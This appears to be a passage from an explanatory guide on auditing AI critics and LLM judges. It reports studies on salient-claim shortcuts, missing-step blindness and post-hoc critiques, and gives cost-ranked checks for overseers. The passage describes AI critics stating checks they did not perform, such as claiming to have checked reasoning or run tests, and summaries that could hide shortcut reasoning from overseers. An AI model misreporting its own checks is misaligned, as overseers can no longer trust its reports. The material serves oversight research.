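The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. Madiraju notes that passing them may be a fair answer to the question, since an answer can follow even if the reader has to fill in a step. But if a judge wrote "I checked the reasoning", an overseer would probably think it had looked for gaps. Gemma-4-26B caught far more invented facts than missing steps, so the same statement can describe two checks of very different quality.

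Asking a model for an extra check can make it perform worse. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. These results come from a single prompt on one small model, so other prompts may work better.

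Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied a similar shortcut in models that check scientific claims against evidence. A claim usually makes several assertions, c₁ to cₙ, and one of them, c*, is the most prominent. The two ways of checking are

full check: accept only if the evidence supports every one of c₁, …, cₙ

salient-constraint check: accept if the evidence supports c*

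Most benchmarks put the error in the prominent part of a false claim, where both methods find it. Liu and colleagues wrote false claims whose main point was true, with the error in a less prominent part that often required combining pieces of evidence. These are the results on charts for four of their eight models:

| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a true main point rejected | True claims accepted |
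|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 83.1% | 52.6% |
| o4-mini | 87.8% | 63.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.3% | 60.6% | 75.6% |

All eight models did worse on the new claims, on charts and on two other kinds of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held up fairly well but rejected nearly half of the true claims. Liu and colleagues then gave Gemini stricter instructions, including one to list every part of a claim before judging it. Gemini then caught more of the difficult false claims but also rejected more true ones. Listing more checks seems to have made Gemini more likely to reject claims but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

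The written reasoning sometimes showed the shortcut. On clinical-trial reports, a model judge scored the thoroughness of Gemini's reasoning from 0 to 100. The average was 91 when Gemini correctly rejected a difficult false claim and 65 when it accepted one. An overseer who saw the full reasoning might notice that it stopped after the main point, but a summary could hide this.

Some planted faults should therefore be in less prominent places. Suppose the specification for the averaging function also says to ignore missing values. The function should then return zero for a list that contains only missing values, but a critic has to combine two requirements to see this. A critic could catch a planted fault that replaces zero with "None" and still miss that case.

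### Can a model do the auditing?

Logs and critiques can run to many thousands of words, so an overseer may want another model to check them. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models on maths solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version. In the first test, the model judged a single step after reading the steps before it. In the second, it read the whole solution and had to find the broken step, if there was one.

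| Model | Broken step flagged | Sound step flagged | Broken solution flagged | Sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The models were much more reliable on single steps than on whole solutions. When they read whole solutions, they wrongly flagged 40% to 55% of the sound ones. Even o4-mini, the best at locating the fault, named the exact step only 68% of the time. An overseer who uses such a model as an auditor should get better results by asking about one stated check at a time than by asking whether the whole critique holds up.

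Missing steps were even harder to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution and asked the models to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, so they aren't fully independent of the models under test, but 3 is plainly too high for a solution missing most of its middle steps.

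Models can also accept too many unsupported claims when they compare claims with logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims that their matching rules couldn't settle and judged 63 of them unsupported. Their model had accepted 37 of those 63 and rejected 7 of the 36 supported claims. After that, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Stronger models do better when the question is specific. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check single requirements against records of coding agents' work. The records averaged 49,400 tokens. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of met and unmet requirements that a model labelled correctly. On requirements about tool use, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. Human annotators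 averaged 90.5% across all the coding requirements. The best models may therefore be about as good as a trained person at checking whether a log contains a test run, but some models are much less accurate.

Another kind of audit checks whether a critique supports its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check this for critiques by two smaller models. The smaller models wrote the critique before the verdict in one condition and after it in the other. Critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it in seven of eight settings.

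Those critiques can't have produced the verdict, so high consistency is no evidence that the reasons caused it. The audit is still worth running because it can catch a critique that describes a failure and then concludes "correct", a contradiction that human readers often overlook. Tapwal and colleagues locked the evidence before the verdict, which prevents the critic from composing its reasons afterwards.

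### What to check first

The audits differ greatly in cost. The times for the quick ones here are rough guesses.

| Audit | Cost | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search a log for a test run | Seconds, if the harness keeps a log | Whether the critic ran the tests |
| Rerun the tests or redo a calculation | Seconds to minutes | Whether the result is right |
| Look up a quotation | About a minute | Whether the source supports the claim |
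| Have a second model review the work and a third judge it | $0.002 to $0.76 per problem | Whether the verdict holds up |
| Have people check a long record | About 12 minutes per requirement | Whether the record supports the claim |
| Run a planted-fault test with 100 pairs | 200 reviews, plus the work of planting the faults | How often the critic performs a check |

The dollar figures are the costs per problem of one critic's comment and one judge's verdict in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from the cheapest pair of models to the most expensive. The 12 minutes come from Peng and colleagues, whose annotators spent about 500 hours labeling 2,458 requirements, which included labeling each one twice independently and settling disagreements.

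An overseer with only a minute should start with the stated check that matters most to the verdict and leaves a record. For the averaging function, this is the test run. If there is no log, running the tests is probably quicker than finding out whether the critic ran them. With another minute, the overseer should try an input that the critique doesn't mention, because many of the wrong approvals in the debate experiment came from judges that tried only the cases they were given.

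Statements such as "I considered the empty list" deserve no credit on their own, but the overseer can ask the critic to replace them with something checkable. "On an empty list the function returns 0" is only a few words longer and is easy to test. Similarly, the overseer can ask a critic that says "I read the specification" to quote the relevant line.

Planted-fault tests make more sense for the critic's developer, who can run them once for each version and publish the results for every stated check. An overseer who reviews many functions can get some of the same protection by checking a random sample of logs. If 20% of a critic's claims to have run the tests are false, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one false claim (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even if all ten are true, up to a quarter of the critic's claims could still be false, so the overseer should keep sampling.
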